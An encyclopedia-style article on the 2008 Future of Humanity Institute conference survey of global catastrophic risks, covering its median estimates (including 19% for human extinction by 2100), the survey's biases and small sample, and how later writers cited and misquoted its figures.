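# The 2008 Oxford survey of global catastrophic risks

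## The conference, the questionnaire and its results

The 2008 Oxford survey of global catastrophic risks was an informal questionnaire about disasters that might kill very large numbers of people, or everyone, before 2100. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at the University of Oxford, gave it to participants at a conference it held from 17 to 20 July 2008. Sandberg and Bostrom, two of the institute's researchers, wrote up the answers in a five-page technical report, *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (2008). The median estimate of the chance of human extinction before 2100 was 19%, and other writers have quoted that figure ever since.

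A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to people worldwide, whether or not humanity survives. Human extinction is the extreme case. Existential catastrophe is a wider category than extinction. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defines an existential risk as the risk of an outcome that would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential", so a permanent world dictatorship could qualify even if most people survived. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. People who collect guesses often prefer it to the average because a few extreme answers barely move it.

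### FHI and its conference

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005, initially for three years, with money from James Martin, a benefactor of the university. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), Anders Sandberg, who was one of its researchers on the ethics of human enhancement, recalls a small group short of funds, with three salaried researchers besides the director. Much of the group's work was on human enhancement. Members had worried about artificial intelligence for years, but by his account it became a major focus of their research only after 2009, when the AI chapter of a book Bostrom was writing grew into a separate book. The 2008 survey therefore predates FHI's reputation as a centre for AI risk. The institute later grew to about 40 people. The university's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020, and the institute closed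 on 16 April 2024.

The conference met at Oxford's Saïd Business School and doubled as a book launch. Oxford University Press had just published a collection of essays that Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković, *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), and the two editors wanted to bring some of its authors together, according to a participant's note, IEET's *Some Pics from the Catastrophic Risk Conference at Oxford* (2008). Bostrom thought it might be the first conference ever to take in the whole range of such risks. That remark comes from Ronald Bailey, who covered the event for an American magazine while FHI paid his travel costs, and who described a small audience on the opening evening in Reason's *Will Humanity Survive the 21st Century?*

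The talks covered a wide range of risks. According to the conference's *Lecture Abstracts* (2008), Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist at CERN, planned to discuss fears about new high-energy experiments, and Peter Taylor planned to explain how insurers model catastrophic losses and where their models fall short. Other speakers dealt with comets, exploding stars, the influenza of 1918, nuclear terrorism and climate change. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, spoke about AI, and Mike Treder and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, spoke about molecular nanotechnology, a hypothetical way of building things atom by atom. Sandberg gave a talk with Toby Ord and Rafaela Hillerbrand on a problem that affects the whole subject. When an expert calculates a tiny probability of disaster, the chance that the calculation contains a mistake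 may be far larger than that probability.

### Estimates before 2008

Anyone who wanted a number for humanity's prospects before the conference had few to choose from, and they measured different things.

In *The end is nigh* (1996), the philosopher John Leslie reviewed dangers from nuclear war to runaway warming and started from a "guesstimate" of about 5% for extinction within five centuries. He then raised it to 40% because of the doomsday argument, a probabilistic argument that he credits to the cosmologist Brandon Carter. By Leslie's count, roughly one in ten of all the humans ever born is alive today. People living now hold a fairly ordinary place in the sequence of human lives if humanity dies out soon, but they are among a minute fraction born near the start if it lasts for millions of years and spreads through the galaxy. Leslie held that we should be reluctant to believe ourselves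 so exceptional, and should shift our confidence towards early extinction. Going from 5% to 40% by Bayes' rule requires treating our position in history as about thirteen times likelier if the end is near than if it is not.

In his book, due out the month after that article, Leslie was slightly more optimistic. He put the chance of avoiding extinction for five centuries at "perhaps as high as 70 per cent", which is the source of the 30% risk that later lists attribute to him. Spread evenly over the five centuries, that is about 7% per century. Ronald Bracewell, an electrical engineer, quoted Leslie's estimate in Times Higher Education's *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996) and complained that, after so much discussion of risk assessment, Leslie merely reported what he felt inclined to say.

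In *Our Final Century* (2003), the astronomer Martin Rees gave a more pessimistic estimate over a shorter period. He thought the odds were "no better than 50-50" that "our present civilisation on earth" would last to 2100. Sir Crispin Tickell, who gave the opening lecture at the Oxford conference five years later, quoted this estimate and doubted it in his review, *A darker future for our pale blue dot* (2003). Rees's estimate was about civilisation, which could collapse without humanity dying out, but the book's subtitle blurred this distinction by referring to a "50/50 Threat to Humanity's Survival".

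Bostrom had written in 2002 that it would be "misguided" to put the probability of existential disaster below 25%, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He described this as his subjective opinion and gave no time frame. The Stern Review, the British government's 2006 study of the economics of climate change, assumed in its model a 0.1% chance each year that humanity would come to an end, as a reason for giving slightly less weight to the welfare of later generations. Compounded over a hundred years, that is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%.

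Each of these numbers was one author's judgement or a modelling assumption, and no two authors had estimated the same outcome over the same period. A questionnaire at a conference could at least gather many people's estimates of the same outcomes over the same period.

### The questions and the medians

Participants gave their best guess at the chance that disasters of different types would happen before 2100. For each of eight named risks they estimated the chance of at least one million dead, of at least one billion dead (roughly a seventh of the people then alive) and of human extinction. They also gave one figure for the overall risk of extinction from any cause. These are the medians, which Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to take "with a grain of salt":

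| Cause of death | 1 million or more killed | 1 billion or more killed | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons made with molecular nanotechnology | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI (all deaths) | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars together, civil wars included | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Worst single engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars together | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Worst single nanotech accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
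| Worst single natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All nuclear terrorism together | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Any cause, before 2100 | not asked | not asked | 19% |

War and natural disease had the highest median estimates for killing at least a million people. For extinction, superintelligent AI and nanotechnology weapons, neither of which existed in 2008, tied for the highest median. Sandberg described a similar mood at the meeting in a blog post a few days later, *Yaaay! We're doomed!* (2008). He listed the top existential concerns as bioweapons, nanoweapons, superintelligence and "other bangs", meaning extinction events that nobody has thought of yet. In Reason's *The End of Humanity*, Bailey wrote that the speakers on nuclear war and nuclear terrorism conceded that neither could cause human extinction, while AI and nanotechnology were presented as dangers that could. The survey respondents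 did not quite rule out extinction by nuclear war, giving it a median probability of 1%.

For superintelligent AI, meaning an AI far more capable than people across nearly all tasks, the median estimates were 10% for at least a million deaths, 5% for at least a billion and 5% for extinction. For natural pandemics they were 60%, 5% and 0.05%. Respondents probably pictured two different kinds of disaster. A disease can kill on a huge scale and still leave survivors, because some people are remote and some resist infection, but respondents seem to have expected AI either to stay within bounds or to kill everyone. Yudkowsky argued for roughly this in his lecture, according to Reason's summary. An AI able to rewrite its own code could improve itself very fast, and if its goals were hostile to people there would be no final battle, no place to hide and no second attempt at building a friendly one.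 On that view, an AI that killed a billion people would be unlikely to stop there. The 10% estimate suggests that respondents did allow for smaller AI disasters, with between a million and a billion deaths.

The equal medians for an AI disaster with a billion dead and for extinction by AI do not show that respondents thought the first was certain to end in the second. Suppose three people answer. One gives 5% for a billion deaths and 5% for extinction, another gives 50% and 10%, and the last gives 1% and 0.01%. Both medians are 5%, yet the second person thinks such a disaster has a one-in-five chance of killing everybody, and the last person one in a hundred. A ratio of medians need not be anyone's conditional probability, and since Sandberg and Bostrom left out blank answers, the two medians in a row may not even come from the same set of people.

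The AI figures are also unconditional, meaning they combine the chance that somebody builds a superintelligent AI before 2100 with the chance that it then kills people. A respondent who thought there was a 50% chance of such an AI being built by then, and answered 5% for extinction, was putting the chance of extinction at 10% if it were built.

Other comparisons in the table need care because the rows count different things. The rows for wars and nuclear terrorism cover all deaths from those causes over the rest of the century, while those for pandemics cover only the single biggest event. Some rows also overlap, since every nuclear war is a war. The median estimate for extinction is higher for nanotech weapons (5%) than for all wars (4%). This makes sense if respondents were thinking of a terrorist or lone attacker, a case Bostrom had described in 2002, when he ranked deliberate misuse of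 nanotechnology as the most likely cause of a sudden extinction. It may equally reflect chance differences in who answered each question.

The 19% is the median answer to its own question, not the total of the rows above it. The eight extinction medians add up to about 17.6%, but medians do not have to add up, so the near match does not confirm either figure. A 19% risk over the 92 years to 2100 is equivalent to a constant risk of about 0.23% a year, and that yearly rate is a little more than twice the one assumed in the Stern Review.

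### Added risks and advice to policymakers

Respondents could also name risks missing from the list. Several added totalitarian world government, disasters caused by climate change, ecological or resource crunches, and "other risks", some specified and some unknowable. Other suggestions included asteroid and comet impacts, electromagnetic pulses, genocide, bad crisis management, high-tech attacks on societies dependent on fragile computer systems, contamination brought back by space probes, and physics experiments. Sandberg, however, wrote in *Yaaay! We're doomed!* that nobody at the meeting took physics disasters seriously. Sandberg and Bostrom report no probabilities for any of these added risks.

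Totalitarian world government fits awkwardly in the questionnaire, which measured every disaster by its death toll. A regime that permanently enslaved humanity would be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, but it could kill too few people to count in any of the three columns. Treder raised this possibility in his talk on nanotechnology. The 19% therefore covers less than Bostrom's 25%, which included such outcomes and also had no deadline, so the gap between the two doesn't show that the participants were more optimistic than he was.

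The questionnaire also asked respondents what they would recommend to policymakers. The answers on nuclear weapons were consistent: disarm, or at least cut arsenals to a size that could not cause an existential catastrophe, reduce stocks of highly enriched uranium, and make accidental launches harder. Respondents showed much interest in defences against the misuse of biotechnology. One option discussed was a global body on catastrophic risk modelled on the UN's climate panel. Some respondents wanted refuges, or preparation for whole categories of disaster instead of individual types.

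Participants disagreed about whether governments should fund AI, nanotechnology and the enhancement of human cognition. Some advised against any funding. Others wanted crash programmes, so that the right people would have the technologies first, understand their dangers and use them against other risks. Much of the disagreement depends on whether anyone can stop the technologies from being developed. Yudkowsky told the conference that no one could control the spread of computers, so somebody would eventually build an advanced AI, and that a friendly one would reduce many other dangers. If he was right, withholding public money would mostly change who builds it first. But a crash programme would create the danger it was meant to manage if development could be halted by agreement. The survey's medians cannot resolve this, because two people could both answer 5% for AI and draw opposite conclusions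 about funding.

Sandberg and Bostrom leave out most of what a reader would need to judge the sample. They do not say how many people answered, though the number was probably small, who they were, or what share of participants returned the form. They print a label for each risk but not the full wording or order of the questions. An appendix plots every answer as a grey dot with a bar at the median, without listing the values. They also do not say when in the four days participants filled in the form, which could have been before the main lectures on AI and nanotechnology on the last morning.

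## What the survey's design can and cannot show

Sandberg and Bostrom explain why they attached a warning to their figures. They name two biases, unpacking and availability, along with "old-fashioned optimism and pessimism", and admit that some of the blank answers they left out may have meant zero. They do not say whether any of these would raise or lower the 19% estimate.

### The biases

Unpacking bias is the tendency to give an event a higher probability when a question breaks it into parts. People who separately estimate their chances of dying from heart disease, cancer and other natural causes tend to reach a higher total than people who give a single estimate for all natural causes. The Oxford form asked about eight causes of extinction. If respondents answered those questions before the overall one, the list had reminded them of specific causes, and their overall estimate of 19% is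 probably higher than it would have been without it. A list can also lower an estimate, because people neglect whatever it leaves out, and this one left out climate change and asteroids. It probably raised the estimate more than it lowered it, since it included the causes that most worried the participants.

The availability heuristic is the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Nobody remembers a human extinction, so the heuristic might lead most people to underestimate the risk. Participants at this conference, however, could hear up to four days of lectures on how extinction might happen, so the bias probably raised their estimates, and more so if they filled in the form near the end. The form also could not measure respondents' optimism, which lowers an estimate, or their pessimism, which raises it.

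Sandberg raised another problem on 24 July 2008, four days after the conference ended. He wrote in *Yaaay! We're doomed!* that simply asking people for likelihoods invites "cognitive biases, politics and mixing up probability with concern". He wasn't writing about the questionnaire in particular, but his criticism also applies to it. Someone who has spent years on bioweapons may write 10% to mean that the danger deserves far more attention than it gets, and such answers would raise the survey's figures.

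Researchers can have political reasons to give a high estimate, such as attracting money to their field, or a low one, such as avoiding looking like cranks. Rowe and Beard report in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* (2018) that Martin Hellman deliberately kept his estimate of the risk of nuclear war low because he thought more people would then take it seriously.

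Sandberg also reported that almost every disagreement at the meeting involved probability in some way, and that it mattered a great deal whether people were thinking of the next 50 years or the whole future. The questionnaire at least settled the time period by fixing the date at 2100.

Most of these effects would have pushed this group's answers up. Their sizes are unknown, so subtracting a few points from the 19% to correct for them would be arbitrary.

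### Blank answers

Blanks could raise the median if people skipped a question because they thought the risk was zero. As an invented example, suppose nine people answer the question about extinction by AI, and write 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 10, 15 and 20%. The median is the fifth answer, 5%. If four more people left the question blank because they thought the risk was zero, including their zeros would make the median the seventh of thirteen answers, 2%.

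If those four people had no opinion, leaving them out was right and the median of 5% is correct. But if any blanks meant zero, the reported median could only be too high, because adding zeros can never raise a median. The rows for AI and nanotechnology seem most likely to be affected, since a respondent who thought superintelligent AI was impossible had an obvious reason to skip its row. The 19% is probably less affected, because few people attend a conference on human extinction believing that its probability is exactly zero. A blank there more likely came from somebody who didn't want to guess.

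### How many people answered

The survey is cited as having 13 respondents, but that figure does not come from the survey report. Michael Aird gives it in a footnote to *Database of existential risk estimates* (MichaelA, 2020). He took it from the appendix to *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020).

Two of those three reviewers had published an earlier version of the same list of estimates, at the end of Rowe and Beard. That version doesn't give the number of respondents to the Oxford survey, which it describes only as an informal survey of conference participants, although it gives 170 and 352 respondents for two later surveys of AI researchers. The reviewers may have later asked Sandberg or Bostrom, or counted the grey dots in the survey report's appendix. If they counted dots, 13 is a minimum, because anyone who left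 that question blank has no dot.

In the spreadsheet that accompanies his post, Aird (2020) notes that the same appendix describes the survey's predictions as having no time frame. He thinks this is a mistake, and according to the survey report, participants did estimate the chance of disasters before 2100. The appendix may contain other mistakes about the survey, so "around a dozen, according to a later review" is about as much as the evidence supports.

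If there were 13 respondents, the median is the seventh answer when ranked by size. If they were also a random sample from a large population of similar people, each would have an even chance of answering above or below that population's true median. The chance that two or fewer of the 13 answered below it would be 92 in 8,192, or about 1.1%, and the chance that two or fewer answered above it would be the same. The range from the third-lowest answer to the third-highest would therefore contain the true median about 98% of the time. Dropping one more answer at each end would reduce that to about 91%, so a range with at least 95% confidence can exclude only the two lowest and two highest answers. On a subject where one sensible person may say 2% and another 50%, that range is very wide. The true uncertainty is larger still, because the respondents were not a random sample.

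A median of 19% is a little odd, because people usually guess probabilities such as 10, 20 or 25%. If the number of answers was odd, the median is one person's answer, so someone must have written 19%, perhaps after adding up their guesses for the separate risks. If the number was even, the median is normally the midpoint of the two middle answers, which could have been 18% and 20%, or 8% and 30%.

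### Adding up the medians

Whether it even makes sense to add up the eight extinction medians, which total 17.58%, depends on how respondents read the question. If each answer meant "the chance that this is what finally kills everyone", the events exclude one another, because humanity can die out only once, and their probabilities simply add. If it meant "the chance that this would kill everyone, provided nothing else did so first", the chances of surviving each risk have to be multiplied. Treating the risks as independent, that gives

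1 − (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.995 × 0.9995 × 0.9997) ≈ 16.4%.

The figure for all wars already includes nuclear wars, and without their separate 1% the combined risk is about 15.6%. Another risk of 4% would bring the total to 19%. That 4% might be the respondents' allowance for dangers missing from the list, such as the unforeseen "other bangs" that Sandberg mentioned in his blog post.

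The data do not support that reading. Such a gap can appear even when every respondent is perfectly consistent, as with these three invented people and two risks:

| | Risk A | Risk B | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Second person | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Third person | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Median | 0% | 0% | 10% |

Nobody in the group feared a third, unlisted danger, but anyone who saw only the bottom row would conclude that they did. Medians can also add up to more than the median total. If one person gives 10% to both risks, another gives 10% only to A, and the last gives 10% only to B, each risk has a median of 10%. The two medians add up to 20%, but the median total is 10%.

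Averages avoid this problem as long as everybody answers every question, but a few very high guesses can raise them a lot. In July 2019, forecasts of human extinction by 2100 on the website Metaculus had a median of 1% and an average of 8%, according to Aird's spreadsheet.

A better check would compare each respondent's overall figure with the sum of their eight answers. It would also give some sign of unpacking bias, which should make the sums higher than the overall figures. But Sandberg and Bostrom plot each question separately and do not show which dots belong to the same respondent.

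The survey also cannot show how dangerous the respondents thought superintelligent AI would be if somebody built it. The survey had no question about how likely such an AI was by 2100, so the 5% cannot be converted into a risk conditional on its arrival. Even that question would not have been enough. Beard and colleagues point out that combining the median for AI's arrival with the median for extinction if it arrives can give a substantially different figure from the group's median for extinction by AI. Suppose three people put the chance of arrival at 90%, 50% and 10%, and the chance of extinction given arrival at 10%, 20% and 5%. Multiplying the two medians, 50% and 10%, gives 5%, but the three people's own overall risks are 9%, 10% and 0.5%, with a median of 9%.

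### Who filled in the form

Most readers first object that people who go to a conference about global catastrophes already expect one. This objection came up in a 2010 thread on LessWrong, a discussion forum about rationality and AI, titled *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?* SIAI is the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's employer. The original poster asked the institute's supporters what data they had based their estimates on, and a commenter offered the Oxford medians.

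A critic objected that the respondents had chosen to attend a conference on such risks because they thought them important, which biased the sample toward high estimates. The defence was that most attendees were experts on asteroids, nuclear and biological weapons, astrophysics or cost-benefit analysis rather than AI, yet their median estimate for AI risk was more than a quarter of their median for total risk. The estimates might also have been high because the attendees knew the most about these dangers. Perhaps most people dismiss them without thinking, and would give higher estimates if they looked into the facts.

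The range of lectures supports the claim about who attended. But the two parts of the defence conflict. If the respondents were not AI specialists, they had no professional stake in a high figure for AI, but they were also not the people who knew the most about it. An asteroid researcher's guess about superintelligent AI is a lay opinion, even after a good lecture. The argument from knowledge is stronger for the 19% overall estimate, because a mixed group of specialists might together know more than the specialists in any one field.

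The defence is also about the people who attended, but only those who handed in a form affected the medians. With 13 answers, only seven people had to write 5% or more for the AI median to be 5%. Several of the seven could have been the speakers on AI and nanotechnology or their colleagues. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, two biosecurity researchers whom MichaelA quotes, complained that the survey did not account for response bias, the possibility that people who answer differ from those who don't.

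Steve Rayner, another of the speakers, discussed why only some people are catastrophists. According to Sandberg's summary in *Yaaay! We're doomed!*, Rayner linked catastrophist thinking to egalitarian group values, and its absence to competitive, market-minded people. If Rayner was right, an audience's social outlook affects its estimates whatever the facts are.

Selection probably raised the 19% estimate above what a broader group of scientists would have given, but that does not show the estimate is too high. Volcanologists worry more about volcanoes than other people do, partly because they know more about them. To separate the effects of knowledge and temperament, FHI could have surveyed the same people before and after the lectures, or surveyed similar experts who did not attend. Sandberg and Bostrom report neither comparison.

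### Simple aggregation and the alternatives

The survey used simple aggregation, which means collecting separate opinions and reporting their average or median, with no training, discussion or weighting. The case for this method goes back to a theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. If people judge a yes-or-no question independently, and each is a little more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. For example, if each of 13 people has a 60% chance of being right, their majority is right about 77% of the time.

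Both conditions matter. If all 13 repeat what one persuasive lecturer told them, the group is no more accurate than that lecturer. If a shared bias lowers each person's chance of being right to 40%, the majority is right only about 23% of the time, and a bigger group does even worse. Beard and colleagues think conference surveys are especially weak on independence because it is hard to keep participants from influencing each other. They suggest collecting answers anonymously and remotely, although even that may not be enough in a close-knit field. The Oxford participants' host, Bostrom, had also already published an estimate, saying it would be "misguided" to go below 25%. Participants who remembered this could have used that number as a starting point.

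Beard and colleagues examined 67 published claims about the likelihood of existential hazards and rated the methods behind them. Their scale runs from very low to high, and these are three of the results:

| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use for small groups | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Simple aggregation | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
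| Structured elicitation | Medium to high | Medium | Low | Medium |

The ratings are also informal judgements, but their order is plausible. A survey of a dozen people improves on a lone author's guess, such as those by Leslie and Rees, because it shows whether others agree. It scores low on uncertainty because most such surveys report a single number and omit how confident the respondents were. It scores low on utility because the later review's rating covered more than ease of communication. It also included credibility with scientists and insight into how to manage the risk, and a bare percentage offers little of either. Two years earlier, Rowe and Beard had rated simple aggregation high for ease of communication, and a figure like 19% is easy to repeat.

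How much this matters depends on how the estimates are used. Rowe and Beard distinguish predicting a catastrophe, which needs an accurate probability, from setting priorities, which may need only a ranking. The survey is more useful for ranking. Its median for extinction by AI is a hundred times its median for a natural pandemic, so the biases would have to be enormous, and very uneven between the two risks, to misrepresent which one respondents thought more likely. One more response could change the order of nanotech weapons at 5% and all wars at 4%. The ranking records only what respondents believed, and their agreement is weak evidence that they were right.

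Tonn and Stiefel (2013), in *Evaluating Methods for Estimating Existential Risks*, went further and held that no existing estimate of extinction risk rested on a rigorous method. They compared seven methods against nine criteria, among them effort, transparency, credibility with policymakers and accuracy in other fields. Simple elicitation, roughly what FHI did, was one of the seven. Several of the others would have repaired particular faults in the Oxford form:

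- In the "whole evidence Bayesian" approach, the assessor divides the risk into threats that exclude one another and gives each a probability. Nuclear war could not then appear twice, and each person's answers would add up.
- A Bayesian network is a diagram of causes in which every link has a conditional probability. It would have required respondents to say how likely superintelligent AI was, and how likely extinction was if it arrived.
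- In evidential reasoning, the assessor states how far each piece of evidence supports survival and how far it supports extinction, and may leave the rest uncommitted. Beard and colleagues give the example of human adaptability, which somebody might take as 30% support for surviving the next thousand years and 10% support for not surviving, with 60% left open. An Oxford respondent who had no idea about nanotechnology could have said so, instead of guessing or leaving a blank.

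Another of their methods asks people to imagine one extinction scenario after another and judge how typical each is of all possible futures before giving an overall figure. This makes the reasoning visible, but it can also easily produce unpacking bias.

Tonn and Stiefel recommended combining the methods and showing all the results to a panel of experts before asking for final estimates. Beard and colleagues disagreed because they feared this would blend different perspectives into one, introduce new bias and cost so much that researchers would give up. They preferred to match the method to the risk, and wanted much wider use of structured elicitation, such as the Delphi technique, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then revise their own over two or more rounds. One weakness of Delphi is that some people will move towards the group merely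 to avoid standing out.

A careful interviewer can also find out what an expert means by a blank or a zero. Beard and colleagues describe unpublished interviews by David Manheim with specialists in infectious disease, who at first tended to deny that a natural disease could kill a billion people. Manheim asked them for a fundamental reason why it could not happen, and then what properties such a disease would need. All but one came to accept that it was possible, and their answers agreed reasonably well. The other still called it impossible, now on the grounds that public health measures would always stop the disease in time. An interviewer who presses experts this way may also persuade some of them to give higher numbers than they believe.

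## How the figures have been cited and misquoted

Sandberg and Bostrom included a paragraph warning readers about their figures. Writers who quote the 19% in a single sentence have to leave out most of that warning, and they have differed in which parts they kept.

### From Bostrom's footnote to Wikipedia

Bostrom himself cited the survey in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012), which the journal Global Policy published the following year. He wrote that estimates of "10-20% total existential risk in this century" were fairly typical among people who had examined the issue. In a footnote, he supported this with the survey's 19% figure, which he described as the median from an "informal poll among mainly academic experts", and added that the respondents did not necessarily represent the wider expert community. The footnote is also useful because the survey report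 does not describe the respondents.

The caveats were sound, but Bostrom cited estimates of extinction risk to support a claim about existential risk. The survey's 19% and his other source, the Stern Review's assumption of about 9.5% over a century, both refer to extinction, and they round to the two ends of his 10–20% range. Existential catastrophe is the wider category, so someone who answered 19% for extinction should normally give at least 19% for existential catastrophe. Read that way, the survey supports a range that starts near 20%, the top of Bostrom's. An exception arises because Bostrom used "humanity" to mean all intelligent life originating on Earth. If people died out but left worthy successors, the human species would be extinct without an existential catastrophe.

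His argument depends little on the number. He acknowledged that the most reasonable estimate might be much higher or lower. He was concerned mainly because humanity could lose so much that, in his view, even a small probability is important.

Wikipedia's editors kept other parts of the warning in the October 2021 version of *Global catastrophic risk*. They described "an informal survey of experts at a conference" and repeated the advice to take the results "with a grain of salt". But they left out the word "median" and wrote that the survey had "estimated a 19% risk", which sounds like a figure the participants had agreed on. A table below listed extinction estimates for all eight risks, without the estimates for a million or a billion deaths. The passages on AI and biotechnology, much further down, gave the 5% for AI and the 2% for engineered pandemics with no caveat, so a reader who looked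 up only one of those topics would have missed the warning.

By late 2026 editors had removed the 19%, the table and the warning from that article. But both figures now appear in the encyclopedia's article on catastrophe scenarios, and the 5% is also in its article on human extinction, with no mention that the survey was informal.

### The "5 to 19 percent" range

The survey also spread through effective altruism, a movement whose members look for the most effective ways to do good. Aird points to three articles citing it from 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation in the movement. 80,000 Hours did not necessarily accept the survey's result. Aird's spreadsheet lists a 2017 estimate, by the organisation or its co-founder Ben Todd, that extinction risk in the next century was "probably at or above 3%".

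In July 2018 Liv Boeree, a science presenter and former professional poker player, wrote in Vox of a "5 to 19 percent chance of complete human extinction" by the end of the century, and referred to the FHI survey. The upper figure is the survey's median, but the lower one has no obvious source. In *Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk?* (2018), a member of the Effective Altruism Forum named Rhys asked where it came from, and none of the replies explained it. One guess is that it is the survey's median for extinction by AI, in which case Boeree would have used the risk from one cause as the lower limit for all causes. Another is that it comes from the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation whose 2016 report put the risk of extinction at 0.05% or more a year, or about 5% a century.

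Rhys had been telling people that the chance of extinction by 2100, "or in 100 years", was about 10%, or 5–19%. Rhys listed four sources: the survey, the Stern Review, Boeree's article and a 2016 report by FHI and the Global Priorities Project. By Rhys's account, Boeree's article referred to the survey, and the 2016 report referred to both the survey and the Stern Review. Apart from Boeree's unexplained 5%, the four sources therefore relied on one questionnaire and one modelling assumption. Rhys partly recognised this, and admitted that the best support available for the 10% was "an informal survey circulated at an x-risk conference in 2008".

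In the replies, one reader who had been an effective altruist for four years was "thoroughly shocked" and concluded that if knowledgeable people held estimates like these, the whole movement should work only on extinction risk. Another pointed out that this doesn't follow, because it also matters how much a donation can reduce the risk. Simon Beard, one of the reviewers of estimation methods, warned that when researchers publish a range, commentators soon reduce it to a single figure, whether the middle, the top or the bottom. In this case, a single figure was somehow turned into a range.

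### A cost-effectiveness calculation

Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, used the survey as an input to a calculation. They wanted to know what it would cost to save a year of life by making human extinction from disease less likely. No historical record supplies the probability, so they tried three ways of estimating it. The first was to take the survey's extinction medians for natural pandemics, 0.05%, and engineered pandemics, 2%. Their formula was

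cost per life-year = C / (N × L × R).

C is $250 billion, a rough estimate of the cost of bringing the world's human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards and keeping them there for a century. N is the expected number of extinctions in that century, from 0.0005 to 0.02. L is the number of life-years that extinction would destroy, about 10^16, assuming the population would otherwise stay at 10 billion for the next 1.6 million years. R is the share of the risk that the spending would remove, assumed to be 1%. With the 2% figure (N = 0.02), the cost is $250 billion / (0.02 × 10^16 × 0.01), or 12.5 cents per life-year. With 0.05% (N = 0.0005), it is $5.

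The second method started from a risk assessment of laboratory research on dangerous pathogens. They estimated a 0.016% to 0.8% chance each year that such research would cause a pandemic, and gave each pandemic a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending in existential catastrophe. The third method extrapolated from past wars and terrorist attacks. In the terrorism data, for example, attacks that kill ten times as many people are about a third as common. They extended that pattern to attacks killing more than 5 billion people, and assumed that a tenth of these would lead to extinction.

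| Method | Risk per century | Cost per life-year | Cost with a 5% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 survey | 0.05% to 2% | $0.125 to $5 | $1,300 to $52,000 |
| Pathogen research | 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 | $330,000 to $16 million |
| Wars and terrorism | 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 | $190,000 to $500,000 |

If all future generations count equally, the case for spending to prevent extinction does not depend on the survey. Every method makes preventing extinction far cheaper per life-year than preventing smaller biological attacks, for which the lowest cost Millett and Snyder-Beattie found was $250,000. The survey matters in the last column, where a 5% discount rate gives distant generations almost no weight. There, only the survey's figures put the cost below $100,000 for a year of healthy life, which Millett and Snyder-Beattie took as a reasonable price in rich countries.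 On the other two methods, as they acknowledged, ordinary healthcare is the better purchase. The case for such spending by a government that cares mainly about people alive now therefore rests on the guesses of around a dozen people at a conference.

"Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity" acknowledges that the survey's estimates were "likely highly subjective and unreliable", partly because nobody had calibrated the respondents beforehand. Calibration means practising on questions with known answers until about a tenth of the things a person rates at 10% likely turn out to be true.

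"Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity" says the survey directly measured the "probability of extinction from bioweapons". However, its range of 0.05% to 2% combines answers to two separate questions, the first about natural pandemics and the second about engineered ones. The 2% alone gives a cost of 12.5 cents per life-year saved, or $1,300 with discounting. The higher costs of $5 and $52,000 come from the figure for natural pandemics, so the mistake made biosecurity look less cost-effective than the survey's own numbers would. Even the 2% is not quite a figure for weapons, since an engineered pandemic could also start with a laboratory accident.

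### Thorstad's criticism

The philosopher David Thorstad has criticised Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimates in a series of blog posts. In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (2023), he repeated two objections from the previous instalment. The first was that many of the estimates were orders of magnitude lower than those of leading effective altruists, who put the risk of existential catastrophe from biological causes by 2100 at between 1% and 3.3%. The second was that Millett and Snyder-Beattie gave "little in the way of credible support" even for their own low figures.

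The survey's 2% falls inside the effective altruists' range, so the first objection applies only to the other two methods, whose highest result, 0.014%, is about seventy times lower than 1%. The conference participants therefore roughly agreed with later effective altruists, while the methods that started from data gave much lower estimates. One explanation, close to Thorstad's view, is that the two groups shared an exaggerated view of the danger. Millett and Snyder-Beattie had a different explanation. Their data came from the past, but they thought most of the risk would come from future technology that makes advanced bioweapons much easier to build.

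The second objection is stronger. The risk assessment behind the laboratory method does not discuss existential risk, according to Thorstad, and its largest modelled death toll is 80 million. To get from there to extinction, Millett and Snyder-Beattie used the 1 in 10,000 figure, which they described as "somewhat arbitrary" but also thought very conservative. The survey's 2% has even less support, since Sandberg and Bostrom did not publish any respondent's reasons.

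Thorstad's readers replied mainly to his criticism of another author, Toby Ord, but some of their points also apply to the Oxford survey. One argued that amateur biology might be far more dangerous in 2085 than in 2023, and that nobody could have empirical evidence of this yet. A second granted this but still found the step to a risk of about 3% "ad hoc and opaque". Another complained that Thorstad had supported a claim about what "most experts" believe with very few publications, two of them connected to the same group at King's College. If so, he relied on a small and unrepresentative group of experts, which is also a common complaint about the survey.

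### Kinds of misquotation

Some people have quoted the survey wrongly, in several different ways.

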